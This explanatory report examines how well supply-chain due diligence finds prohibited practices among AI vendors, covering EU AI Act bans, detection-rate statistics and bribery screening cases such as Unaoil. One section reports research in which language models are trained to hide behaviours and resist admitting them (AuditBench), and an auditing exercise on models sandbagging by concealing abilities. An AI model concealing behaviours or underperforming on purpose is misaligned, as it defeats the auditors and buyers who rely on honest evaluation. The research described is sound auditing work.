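# How well supply-chain due diligence detects prohibited practices among AI vendors

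## What supply-chain due diligence is and what it must find among AI vendors

Supply-chain due diligence is the work a company does to find out whether its suppliers, agents or customers are breaking rules or harming people, and to act on what it finds. For example, a clothing brand might ask a factory for payroll records, or a hospital might ask a software firm where the data behind a diagnostic tool came from. A due diligence regime is a set of duties on a company to do this work. Some regimes are statutes backed by fines, and others are voluntary standards that governments promote.

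Governments and large buyers now put similar demands on AI vendors, which are companies that sell or license an AI model, or a product or service built on one. Many of their questions concern general good practice. Finding prohibited practices is harder. These are acts, inputs, capabilities or uses that a law, procurement rule or contract forbids. A vendor that engages in a prohibited practice usually has a reason to hide it, so a check that works on careless but honest suppliers may fail.

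### How a company comes to answer for its suppliers

A company is usually liable for its own acts but not for those of an independent supplier. Legislators have worked around this by making companies liable for what others do on their behalf, banning the sale of goods made through wrongdoing regardless of who committed it, or requiring companies to investigate and publish what they learn. A large customer can achieve much the same effect by contract, and its suppliers often impose the same terms on their own suppliers.

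Voluntary standards reach further. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, issued its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976 and last revised them in 2023. They cover harm that a company causes, contributes to, or is directly linked to through a business relationship involving its products or operations. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) illustrates these distinctions with invented companies. Company X sells a system that monitors workers' emails and camera images and flags negative remarks about the employer. A warehouse operator with a record of union-busting buys the system and uses its output to dismiss organisers, so Company X has contributed to the harm. In another version, a university buys the system for a productivity study, then also uses it to monitor its own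 staff without their consent. Company X has not contributed to this harm, because neither the customer nor the stated purpose gave any warning of it. Company Y buys skin-cancer images from a labelling firm whose workers suffer psychologically from the material. Company Y is directly linked to that harm and should press the firm to change.

In the university case, Company X met the OECD's standard but the misuse still happened, and a check before the sale would probably have found nothing.

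### Minerals, forced labour and bribery

AI is a latecomer to all this, and three older regimes have a longer record.

Conflict minerals are tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold whose trade finances armed groups, above all in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a company that reports to the securities regulator and needs any of these metals for its products must make a reasonable inquiry into their country of origin. If it has reason to believe they may have come from the Congo or a neighbouring country, it must investigate their source and chain of custody and publish a report. The Act does not forbid the company to use the minerals. An EU regulation that took effect in 2021 instead puts the duty on companies that import more than set volumes of the ores and metals, and adds independent audits.

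Forced-labour rules work mainly at the border. The United States has banned imports of goods made with forced labour since the Tariff Act of 1930. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involved forced labour, and the importer has to show otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires much less. Large companies must publish a yearly statement of the steps they have taken, and they may lawfully state that they have taken none.

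Anti-bribery law covers bribes paid through intermediaries such as sales agents and consultants. Under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, a company commits a crime if it pays an agent to win business while aware of a high probability that the agent will pass the money to a foreign official. The UK Bribery Act 2010 goes further, making a company guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Due diligence on agents is therefore more a part of a legal defence than a separate duty, which gives companies a motive to document their checks whether or not the checks find anything.

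### Questionnaires, self-certification, audits and certificates

Companies carry out these duties with a few tools. In a questionnaire, the supplier answers questions about itself. Self-certification is a supplier's signed statement that it complies, with no outside check. In an audit, someone else examines the supplier's records, premises or systems. A certificate is a third party's written confirmation that the supplier met a standard.

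Due diligence methods differ in who checks the supplier's claims. A questionnaire or self-certification relies only on the supplier's word, although a signature can make a false answer a breach of contract or fraud. A certificate is only as reliable as the examination behind it, which can range from a long site visit to a review of documents that the supplier chose to send.

### The OECD's six steps, applied to AI

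The OECD's framework puts the instruments in order. A company should:

1. embed responsible business conduct into its policies and management systems, which includes giving a senior manager the responsibility and telling suppliers what it expects;
2. identify and assess actual and potential harm ("adverse impacts" in the OECD's vocabulary) in its own operations and those of its business partners;
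3. cease, prevent and mitigate that harm;
4. track whether its measures work;
5. communicate what it has done;
6. provide for remediation, or co-operate in it, where appropriate.

A company carries out the steps at the same time and repeats them. Detection happens mostly in step 2, with some help from the complaint and whistleblower channels the company sets up under step 1.

The guidance of 19 February 2026 applies all six to AI. According to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026), every OECD member, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, but it is voluntary. Governments have committed to promoting the underlying Guidelines, and national contact points take up alleged violations, but the recommendations are separate from legal liability. The OECD also warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

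It divides companies into three groups, and one company can belong to several.

- Suppliers of inputs provide data, labelling, code, computing power, hardware or capital. They should find out which of their business partners develop AI, and what kinds of system those partners are building. The mining and manufacture behind the hardware fall outside the guidance, since the OECD covers them elsewhere.
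- Developers and operators of AI systems have the longest list. They should keep a register of their systems, review test results, consult outside experts and affected people, and gather warnings from incident databases, court cases and trade unions. If they cannot examine every system in depth, they can put a short questionnaire to each new one and pass on anything that looks high-risk. The OECD suggests similar screening for sales: criteria that flag a risky customer, and further checks before anyone approves the deal.
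- Users of AI, from banks to manufacturers, should work out where they use it and who made it. Where the risk is low they may stop there.

A supplier or user that comes across a high-risk developer should ask it directly for the information the OECD lists: its commitments to recognised standards, the significant risks it has identified, how it ranked them, what it has done about them, how it tracks results, and what it has done to remedy harm. If the answers are missing or lack detail, the company can turn to academic studies, safety ratings or reports by campaign groups. But because the answers are the developer's own account, a dishonest developer can cover the whole list without revealing a breach. The list also doesn't include which base model the product uses.

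OECD due diligence also has a different purpose from a search for prohibited practices. The OECD wants companies to rank risks by likelihood and severity and deal with the worst first, which is sensible for a firm with thousands of customers. But a company can follow that advice and never examine a supplier that is breaking the law, because it ranked the risk low. Some prohibitions, such as a ban on software from a particular country, may not address any adverse impact of the kind the OECD covers.

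OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, welcomes the six steps, the wide range of companies covered and the weight on consulting affected people. It finds three things missing:

- a list, with worked examples, of the human-rights, labour, environmental and other harms that AI can do;
- a plain statement that governments use AI too, and that repressive ones may misuse it;
- an explicit account of where other AI standards and laws fall short, particularly on consultation and remedy.

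*Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Petterson, 2026) reports that the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD made a similar complaint about the missing risks. The OECD argues that a "risk-agnostic" text will not become outdated. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because the guidance reproduces a list of high-risk uses from other frameworks and names police and intelligence agencies among the types of user to consider. Still, anyone deciding whether a vendor is breaking a prohibition will need to find the prohibitions elsewhere.

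### The prohibitions themselves

The fullest list of prohibited practices is in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, and breaching it carries the Act's highest fines. Eight bans, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, have applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more, points (ba) and (bb). The table paraphrases all ten, with invented examples, and its last column gives the question that would usually expose a breach.

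| Point | What Article 5 bans | Example of a breach | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm, or are likely to | A sales chatbot that tricks people into ruinous loans | What can it do? |
| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of result | A talking toy that dares children to do dangerous things | What can it do? |
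| (ba) | Realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent | An app that "undresses" photographs | What can it do? |
| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | An image generator with no working safeguard against it | What can it do? |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | A welfare office that cuts benefits on a score built from social media habits | What is it used for? |
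| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | A police force that ranks residents by personality profile | What is it used for? |
| (e) | Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | A face-search firm that harvests photographs from social networks | What is in it? |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | A call centre that scores its staff's mood from their voices | What is it used for? |
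| (g) | Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | A camera system that guesses shoppers' religion | What can it do? |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification by police in public places, outside narrow exceptions | Police who scan a crowd for shoplifters | What is it used for? |

Most of these bans cover both selling and using a system, but point (h) covers only use. A vendor can therefore sell live face recognition to a police force without breaching point (h). The police breach it if they use the system for a prohibited purpose.

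The two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). They were not in the Commission's original proposal. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), traces them to the negotiating positions of the Council and the Parliament. Providers and deployers (broadly, those who put a system on the market and those who use it) face separate tests. A provider breaks a ban if the system is intended to make the forbidden material, or if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks a ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output does not count.

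The provider's test is hard to apply from paperwork because it depends on how well a system's filters withstand attempts to get round them. Two image generators with identical brochures can get different results. Under the European Union's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A buyer therefore has to test the system or trust someone who has. For child abuse material, according to the recitals, a defence under national law can cover legitimate red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave.

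Article 5 does not require buyers to investigate their vendors, but other parts of the Act require companies to share information along the supply chain. The European Commission explains that providers of general-purpose models must disclose certain technical information to companies that build on them. For systems the Act classes as high-risk but lawful, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. That duty starts in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

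Procurement bans are narrower and often depend on where a product comes from. In February 2025 the Australian government ordered its departments to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. A tender can go further and exclude any product built on a model from a named company or country. A vendor that adjusts such a model and sells it under its own brand would breach that condition, even if the product's behaviour was faultless.

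The remaining prohibitions come from contracts and usage policies. A model developer may forbid its customers from helping anyone build biological weapons, reselling access in certain countries, or using its model's outputs to train a rival model. A vendor that builds on the model is bound by those limits and normally has to impose them on its own customers.

### Three questions

The questions in the table's last column cover the procurement and contract bans as well, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

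Due diligence must establish a product's provenance, including where the base model and training data came from, who labelled the data, and under what conditions. These facts are settled before the sale. The vendor may have records of them, though it may have bought from a supplier that kept none. The nearest precedents are conflict-minerals and forced-labour checks.

Due diligence must find hidden capabilities, which are things the product can do that the buyer has not heard about, whether or not the vendor knows. The older regimes offer little help because they deal with commodities such as tin, which have no capabilities to disclose. The evidence has to come from the product's behaviour, since a vendor can be sincere but mistaken about what the product can do.

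Downstream use means what customers, and their customers, do with a product after the sale. It is most like the bribery problem, in which a company has to judge what a third party will do out of its sight. The evidence does not exist when the parties sign the contract. Later, it is in usage logs that the vendor may not keep, or on a customer's own machines, which the vendor cannot inspect.

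## How to measure whether a check finds violators

Three numbers describe how well a check works, whether it looks at provenance, hidden capabilities or downstream use:

- the detection rate, which is the share of actual violators that the check flags;
- the false alarm rate, which is the share of compliant vendors that it wrongly flags;
- the base rate, which is the share of all vendors that are violators before any check.

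A buyer usually wants to know something else: how likely is it that a vendor is a violator even though the check found nothing? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate. Then:

chance that a vendor with a clean result is a violator = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

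The top of the fraction is the violators that the check missed. The bottom is everyone who passed, which means the missed violators plus the compliant vendors that the check rightly left alone. For a vendor that the check flags, the formula becomes:

chance that a flagged vendor is a violator = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

If d and f are equal, both formulas return b, and the buyer has learned nothing. This happens when a check flags vendors at random, even though it will catch some violators by luck.

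### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A buyer has 200 vendors, of which 10 are violators, so the base rate is 5%. The buyer runs three checks in turn and drops any vendor that a check flags.

The questionnaire catches 10% of violators and raises no false alarms. A certificate review catches 20% of the remaining violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant vendors, perhaps because their paperwork is out of date. A technical test catches 60% of the violators still left and also wrongly flags 5% of compliant vendors. The fractions in the table are averages.

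| Check | Violators caught | False alarms | Vendors that pass | Share of violators among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | – | – | 200 | 5% |
| Questionnaire | 1 | 0 | 199 | 4.5% |
| Then certificate review | 1.8 | 9.5 | 187.7 | 3.8% |
| Then technical test | 4.3 | 9.0 | 174.4 | 1.7% |
| Technical test alone | 6 | 9.5 | 184.5 | 2.2% |

The questionnaire changes very little. A buyer who was 95% sure of a vendor beforehand is 95.5% sure after a clean set of answers.

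Together, the three checks catch about 7 of the 10 violators and raise 18 or 19 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of the flagged vendors have done nothing wrong. The test alone would have caught 6 violators with 9 or 10 false alarms, so the questionnaire and the certificate review add about one violator and nine false alarms. They may still be worth having, since they are cheap and a signed false answer can help the buyer end the contract later.

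Even this is optimistic, because the table assumes that each check catches its usual share of whichever violators are left, which is true only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the same four violators pass every check. They lie in the questionnaire, obtained their certificates with false records, and built products that behave well under test. However many checks are used, they can then catch at most six violators. The technical test would catch those six by itself, so the other two checks add only false alarms. By removing compliant vendors, they raise the share of violators among those that pass from 2.2% to 2.3%.

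Vendors that deliberately break a prohibition are likely to resemble those four. Extra layers help most when they draw on evidence the vendor does not control.

The base rate, meaning the share of vendors that are violators, matters as much as the quality of the check. If only one of the 200 vendors were a violator, a buyer that checked nobody could truthfully say that 99.5% of its vendors complied. A flag would also be much weaker evidence of a violation. When the technical test is used alone, the share of flagged vendors that are violators would fall from about 39% in the original example to about 6%.

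### Why real detection rates are hard to know

The example started from a known total of ten violators, but a real regulator knows only how many it has found. If it confirms five violators among 200 vendors, there may have been five violators and a check that caught them all, or 50 violators and a check that caught one in ten. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) state formally in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that when the detection rate is unknown, no amount of data from a single round of inspection can reveal the true rate of defects.

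There can be far more actual cases than known ones. Corporate Crime Reporter, in *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, notes that public enforcement data would suggest about one substantiated case per large American company every four years and four months. *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* (Soltes, 2018) used confidential records from several large multinationals and found more than two internally substantiated cases of financial misconduct per company per week. That is at least 450 internal cases for every public one. The ratio shows that enforcement statistics are a poor measure of the number of violations, but it is not a detection rate, since the companies had found these cases themselves and many were probably too small to interest a prosecutor.

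Researchers have three main ways round the problem: inspecting twice, planting violators, and waiting for an event that exposes everyone at once.

### Re-inspection

A second inspector who does not know what the first one found can show how much the first one missed. Suppose inspector A finds six violators and inspector B finds five, including three that A also found. A found three of B's five, which suggests that A's detection rate is 60%. If A's six are 60% of the total, there are about ten violators. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

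The method depends on the two inspections being independent. If four of ten violators deceive both inspectors, A might find the other six and B five of those six. All five of B's names would be on A's list, so the calculation would give A a detection rate of 100% and a total of six violators. Re-inspection is therefore least reliable when violators are good at hiding. It helps if the second inspector uses different methods and is paid by someone else, as in an experiment in Gujarat where researchers had independent teams repeat pollution auditors' measurements.

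An inspector's familiarity with a business also affects how many violations are reported. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been before. They attribute the gap both to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit and to restaurants learning what a particular inspector cares about and fixing that. Only the drop in attention is plainly a failure of detection, but the restaurants' learning points to a risk in running the same published test on an AI product every year, because the vendor can learn to pass it.

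Tax authorities compare examiners to estimate what the weaker ones miss. In random audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013, the US Internal Revenue Service found that people had failed to report 4% of their true income, according to *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025). Official estimates, which correct for what examiners missed, are 11%. But comparing examiners cannot reveal a type of evasion that all of them miss.

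A different kind of audit can find violations that random audits miss. Among the top 0.01% of taxpayers by reported income, random audits suggested that less than 0.05% of the tax due went unpaid. Targeted audits, which reached only 17% of that group each year, found unpaid tax worth 1.2% of what the whole group owed. Sampling error could account for part of the gap, but Guyton and colleagues conclude that the random audits missed some evasion by the richest taxpayers.

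### Planted test cases

A tester who creates the violators knows how many there are. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has often done this under cover. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products for the government's energy-efficiency label. The programme certified 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. The detection rate was 10% if the undecided cases count as misses, and 25% if they count as detections.

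The label relied mainly on self-certification. Only four of the 20 products needed third-party verification. It worked for two of them, and in both cases the programme itself had chosen the firm that did the checking. However, the investigators tested only admission to the programme, and officials said that later tests of products on sale would catch offenders. Even so, the government announced that it would start testing products before awarding the label, ABC30 reported.

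GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes a more recent test, in which investigators applied for subsidised health insurance under 20 false identities. Eighteen still had cover in September 2025. GAO warns that these results do not generalise to everyone enrolled. A planted case tests whether a check catches that particular deception, and real violators may use ones that are easier or harder to detect. Researchers have also posed as suspicious customers to test firms that sell shell companies.

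For AI, the nearest equivalent is a model that researchers have trained to hide something. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and further training makes it unlikely to admit this. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

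The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool. That tool had another AI model write many varied openings of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. The agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so an agent based on a current model would probably do better.

Success rates varied widely around these averages. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 87% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind, success averaged 22% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A check's detection rate therefore depends on the type of violator,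 and a rate measured on easy cases is a poor guide to hard ones.

AuditBench also gives no false alarm rate, because all 56 of its models are hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise that included innocent models. Testers could not reliably tell these from the models that were hiding abilities, but there were too few models to estimate either the detection rate or the false alarm rate.

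Planted cases need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B. If a tester finds nothing in one of the other six, it may be because the model rarely shows the behaviour. The success rates above come from versions built on a larger model. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all of those versions showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model, so the screening result does not undermine those rates.

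### Events that expose everyone at once

When an outside event exposes hidden violations, researchers can see how many of them the usual checks had already found. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was such an event. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies were Andersen clients and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists and investors were also suspicious of the companies.

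Three economists used this to estimate how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They made two assumptions: that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the Andersen clients. The detection rate in normal conditions is then a simple ratio:

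detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, if 6% of the Andersen clients and 2% of the other companies were caught, normal scrutiny would be finding one fraud in three. The economists' estimates of the share detected ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition of fraud. Their preferred estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light, so the economists concluded that about 10% were committing one, whether or not it was ever detected.

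The main weakness is the assumption that all fraud at the Andersen clients was discovered. New auditors had little chance of discovering a price-fixing agreement, for instance. If some fraud stayed hidden, the true detection rate is lower than 33%. The estimate also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, the true rate would be higher. The economists found no sign of this in the years before the collapse, and the difference between the groups disappeared afterwards. Most of the "frauds" are allegations that companies settled or corrections to accounts, and few are proven crimes.

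The one-in-three detection rate is the combined result of auditors, regulators, journalists, investors and whistleblowers watching large listed companies. Most AI vendors get far less attention, so a buyer's questionnaire is unlikely to do as well. Even among listed companies, the estimated detection rate for securities fraud was 47% at large ones and 29% at smaller ones.

An event that exposes violators can also test a single check. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on hidden offshore accounts, and tens of thousands of taxpayers came forward under a disclosure programme. Guyton and colleagues found 98 of them who had already been randomly audited, in audits that examined whether they had reported their foreign accounts. The auditors had flagged fewer than five of the 98.

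That suggests a detection rate below 5%. The sample is small, and the estimate is probably somewhat too low, because anyone an audit had already caught would have had less reason to come forward. But the wider data also suggest that the audits missed much offshore evasion. Almost 7% of the top 0.01% of earners were on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits implied. The same audits were good at finding simpler evasion, such as unreported income from self-employment. Similarly, a thorough audit of an AI vendor's data protection could completely miss a prohibited base model.

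The AI industry has not yet had an event like the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which brought closer scrutiny to the firm's former clients. A leak of a model developer's customer records might be such an event, since it would show which vendors had used the developer's model. A buyer that had kept its old questionnaires and audit reports could then identify the vendors that had denied using the model and count how many of them it had caught.

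### Detection, deterrence and better conditions

Many studies of due diligence measure whether wrongdoing fell after a rule took effect or whether conditions at suppliers improved. Both outcomes matter, but neither shows whether a check can find a violator.

Suppose a new rule frightens six of the ten violators in the example into complying, and the questionnaire then catches none of the other four. The rule has cut violations by 60%, but the questionnaire's detection rate is zero. That might satisfy a regulator, but it should not satisfy a buyer deciding whether to trust a particular vendor, because the remaining violators are the ones the threat of a check did not deter. Conditions can also improve for reasons unrelated to any check, such as higher wages across an industry, or because violators have moved to less demanding customers.

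A check that is better at deterring violations can be worse at detecting them. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections on public transport, explains that uniformed inspectors deter passengers from travelling without a ticket because people see them and expect a check. Inspectors in plain clothes deter less but may catch more of the people who are evading the fare. An announced audit of an AI vendor is like the uniformed inspector. It may prompt the vendor to correct its practices, but it also warns a vendor with something to hide.

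The number of violations a check reports depends on both how many occur and how many inspectors detect. Jin and Lee, in *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, studied what happened when Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. Detected violations rose by 11%, and restaurants may then have gradually made more effort to comply. Someone who saw only the totals could have concluded that hygiene got worse when the device arrived. If the totals later fell, they could not have told whether kitchens were cleaner or inspectors were less careful. Similarly, a regime that reports fewer violations among its AI vendors each year can't tell whether vendors are complying more or its checks are missing more, unless it also plants test cases or re-inspects a sample.

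## Questionnaires and certificates in anti-bribery checks

Anti-bribery checks are a close precedent for asking an AI vendor about practices it has reason to hide. Nobody has a reliable detection rate for these checks, but prosecutors and regulators have described in detail how particular agents passed them and what the companies that hired those agents knew.

### How a company screens a sales agent

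A company that sells abroad often hires a local agent who knows the customers and the rules. The company can also bribe an official through the agent, who hands over part of the commission the company pays.

Suppose a British pump manufacturer wants to sell to a state oil company, and its regional sales manager proposes paying a local agent 5% of the contract's value. The manufacturer's compliance staff would typically take six steps.

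1. Business reason. The sales manager explains why the company needs an agent, why it should be this one, and what work the agent will do. An agent who knows nothing about pumps and appears two weeks before the tender closes may be selling influence.
2. Questionnaire. The agent lists its owners, directors, bank, relatives in government and past investigations, and signs the form. If one owner is the oil minister's brother-in-law, the company has an obvious problem, provided the agent mentions him.
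3. References. The company contacts the agent's bank and former clients. They may reveal that the agent never did the work it boasts of, but the agent usually chooses whom to name.
4. Outside searches. The company, or an investigator it hires, looks through company registers, court records, newspapers and sanctions lists. These can expose a hidden owner or an old prosecution. They show nothing about an agent whose bribes have never come to light.
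5. Contract terms. The contract forbids bribery, lets the company inspect the agent's books and specifies the bank account for payment. An agent who refuses inspection, or wants the money sent to a Swiss account in another name, may be planning to pass it on.
6. Monitoring of payments. Finance staff compare each invoice with the contract and with evidence of work. An unexplained "success fee" could be the bribe itself.

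Much of this evidence comes from the agent or from a sales manager who wants the deal. The main exceptions are the outside searches and the payment records. Five of the six steps take place before the agent has any of the company's money, so they can show that the agent is risky, but only the payment records can reveal a bribe on this contract.

An agent can also go through a review once and show the resulting certificate to every client. TRACE, a non-profit anti-bribery organisation, offers a review in which it assesses a questionnaire, identifies the agent's true owners, and searches the media, litigation records and watchlists. It advertises that this spares multinational companies the cost of screening. The review does save them money, but if the reviewer makes a mistake, every client that relies on the certificate makes the same one.

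### Agents and managers in 427 cases

The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) covers the penalties for bribing foreign officials that authorities imposed between February 1999, when the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention took effect, and June 2014. It found 427 cases in 17 countries, each an enforcement action against one person or organisation (263 people and 164 organisations). A single scheme can therefore appear several times. The cases involved at most 207 separate schemes, and the United States punished 128 of them.

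Intermediaries took part in 71% of the cases, which the OECD rounds up to three in four in its summary. Another 14% involved no intermediary, and the OECD could not tell for the remaining 15%. Intermediaries therefore took part in more than four-fifths of the cases with a clear answer. About 41% of the intermediaries were agents, such as sales agents, distributors and brokers. Another 35% were corporate vehicles, including local consulting firms, companies in tax havens, companies that the official secretly owned, and the briber's own subsidiaries. A company that sends questionnaires only to its sales agents would miss many of these intermediaries.

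The OECD found that a manager paid, authorised or knew of the bribe in 41% of cases, and the chief executive did in 12%. It adds these figures to conclude that senior people were involved in more than half of cases. The total is approximate because the OECD counted each person separately when several took part.

All these figures describe bribery that the authorities caught and punished, and better-hidden schemes may look different.

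Still, the managers' involvement makes any form that people fill in about themselves less reliable. A manager who knows about the bribe can write the business reason, coach the agent on the answers, suggest friendly referees and press the compliance staff to hurry. The file then contains two matching accounts, both from people in the scheme. Even with a longer questionnaire, the detection rate for these violators falls towards zero.

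About a third of the cases reached the authorities because the defendants reported themselves. The OECD examined how the companies among these defendants had found the bribes, and had data for 137 cases. Internal audits uncovered the bribes in 31% of them, checks before a merger or acquisition in 28%, and whistleblowers in 17%. Routine screening of agents is not among the listed sources, although the source is unknown in 16% of cases. Auditors and prospective buyers can examine a company's accounts, where a large commission for little work is visible.

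The comparison somewhat understates how well screening works, because if a company turns a corrupt agent away, that agent pays no bribes for it and no case follows.

### Unaoil's certificate

Unaoil was a Monaco-based group that helped multinational companies win oil and gas contracts. It employed or retained more than 1,400 people at one point, according to the FCPA Clearinghouse's *Enforcement Action Dataset*, a Stanford collection of US bribery cases. Ata Ahsani founded it, and his sons Cyrus and Saman ran it as chief executive and chief operations officer.

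According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oil Executives Plead Guilty for Roles in Bribery Scheme Involving Foreign Officials*, the brothers Cyrus and Saman Ahsani conspired from about 1999 to 2016 to pay millions of dollars in bribes to officials in nine countries, including Iraq, Libya, Kazakhstan and Algeria. They also laundered the proceeds and caused the destruction of evidence. The Justice Department document refers to Unaoil only as an intermediary company in Monaco. A&O Shearman's *United States v. Cyrus Allen Ahsani and Saman Ahsani*, a law firm's summary of the charges, puts the bribes at about $24.75 million in Iraq and $2.5 million in Kazakhstan. The money moved through Swiss banks and shell-company accounts in Hong Kong and the UK. The conspirators wrote in code, and in leaked emails a one-day "holiday" apparently meant $1 million.

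Both brothers pleaded guilty in March 2019. The court docket, reproduced in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Record Excerpts* (2023), shows that the court kept the pleas sealed until October of that year. Saman Ahsani later received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

For years Unaoil could show its clients a certificate from TRACE. *The Art of Conducting Third Party Due Diligence* (Vermeulen, 2016) dates the certification from 2006, which would be about seven years after the bribes began. Vermeulen, a compliance consultant, describes TRACE's process as usually thorough, with extensive documents, training sessions, interviews and reference checks.

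Unaoil passed TRACE's review by using false information and corrupt referees. Vermeulen writes that the leaked files show Unaoil had bribed some of the people who recommended it to TRACE, and that its staff dismissed TRACE's reviewers as "box tickers". According to JD Supra's *The Ahsani's Information*, a commentary on the US charges, managers at client companies who were using Unaoil to pay bribes gave it glowing references in return for kickbacks or other inducements.

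Unaoil's references did not independently confirm its questionnaire answers. Unaoil had chosen its referees, and some of them would have incriminated themselves by telling the truth. A reviewer could still reasonably be reassured by a clean questionnaire followed by praise from several well-known companies.

Vermeulen lists several signs that could have warned outsiders. Unaoil worked on very large contracts in countries known for corruption, and it was hired for its contacts with officials. It had subsidiaries in several tax havens, its owners were extremely rich, and a 2013 article had already accused it of corruption. But there were also innocent explanations. Ata Ahsani was an engineer who had built an oil business in Iran and left after the revolution, which accounted for both his expertise and his contacts. Vermeulen concludes that the case may not have been clear-cut from outside.

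Most of these warning signs would also fit an honest oil consultant in Iraq, so they are weak evidence of bribery. Companies that need an agent will also learn to explain them away. The 2013 accusation was more useful because it was specifically about Unaoil.

TRACE's president, Alexandra Wrage, replied that no review can guarantee against wrongdoing. In Raconteur's *Drilling for the truth in oil scandal*, she compares due diligence to a fire-safety standard, which can identify risks but can't protect against an arsonist. She also said that TRACE had revoked Unaoil's certification because the company had made material misrepresentations during the review. According to Vermeulen, TRACE admitted its mistake soon after the scandal broke. BriefGlance's *'Bribe, Inc.' Emmy Nod Spotlights Global Fight Against Corruption* (2026) reports that TRACE later largely funded a documentary about Unaoil.

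Wrage's comparison is fair, but it concedes a lot. A client worried about bribery is looking for the arsonist.

TRACE (2016) warns, in a disclaimer on a certificate it issued to a logistics company, that certification does not guarantee against past or future wrongdoing and that companies can be certified despite some red flags. It advises business partners always to ask for the full report. Certified companies stress other things, as when the shipping group Noatum advertised its certificate as a credential that distinguishes it from competitors. A client who sees the certificate but never reads the report could easily miss the doubts that the reviewers recorded.

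A leak of internal emails to journalists at Fairfax Media in Australia and *The Huffington Post* eventually exposed Unaoil. They published their investigation on 30 March 2016. Unaoil denied the allegations and said that it was the victim of extortion, as OCCRP's *Unaoil Says It Was Victim of Extortion, Denies Multi-Billion Dollar Corruption Allegations* (2016) reported. The Unaoil entry in TRACE's public database of bribery cases lists media reporting as the means of discovery. According to the entry, Monaco's police raided Unaoil the day before publication because British investigators expected it to destroy evidence once the articles appeared.

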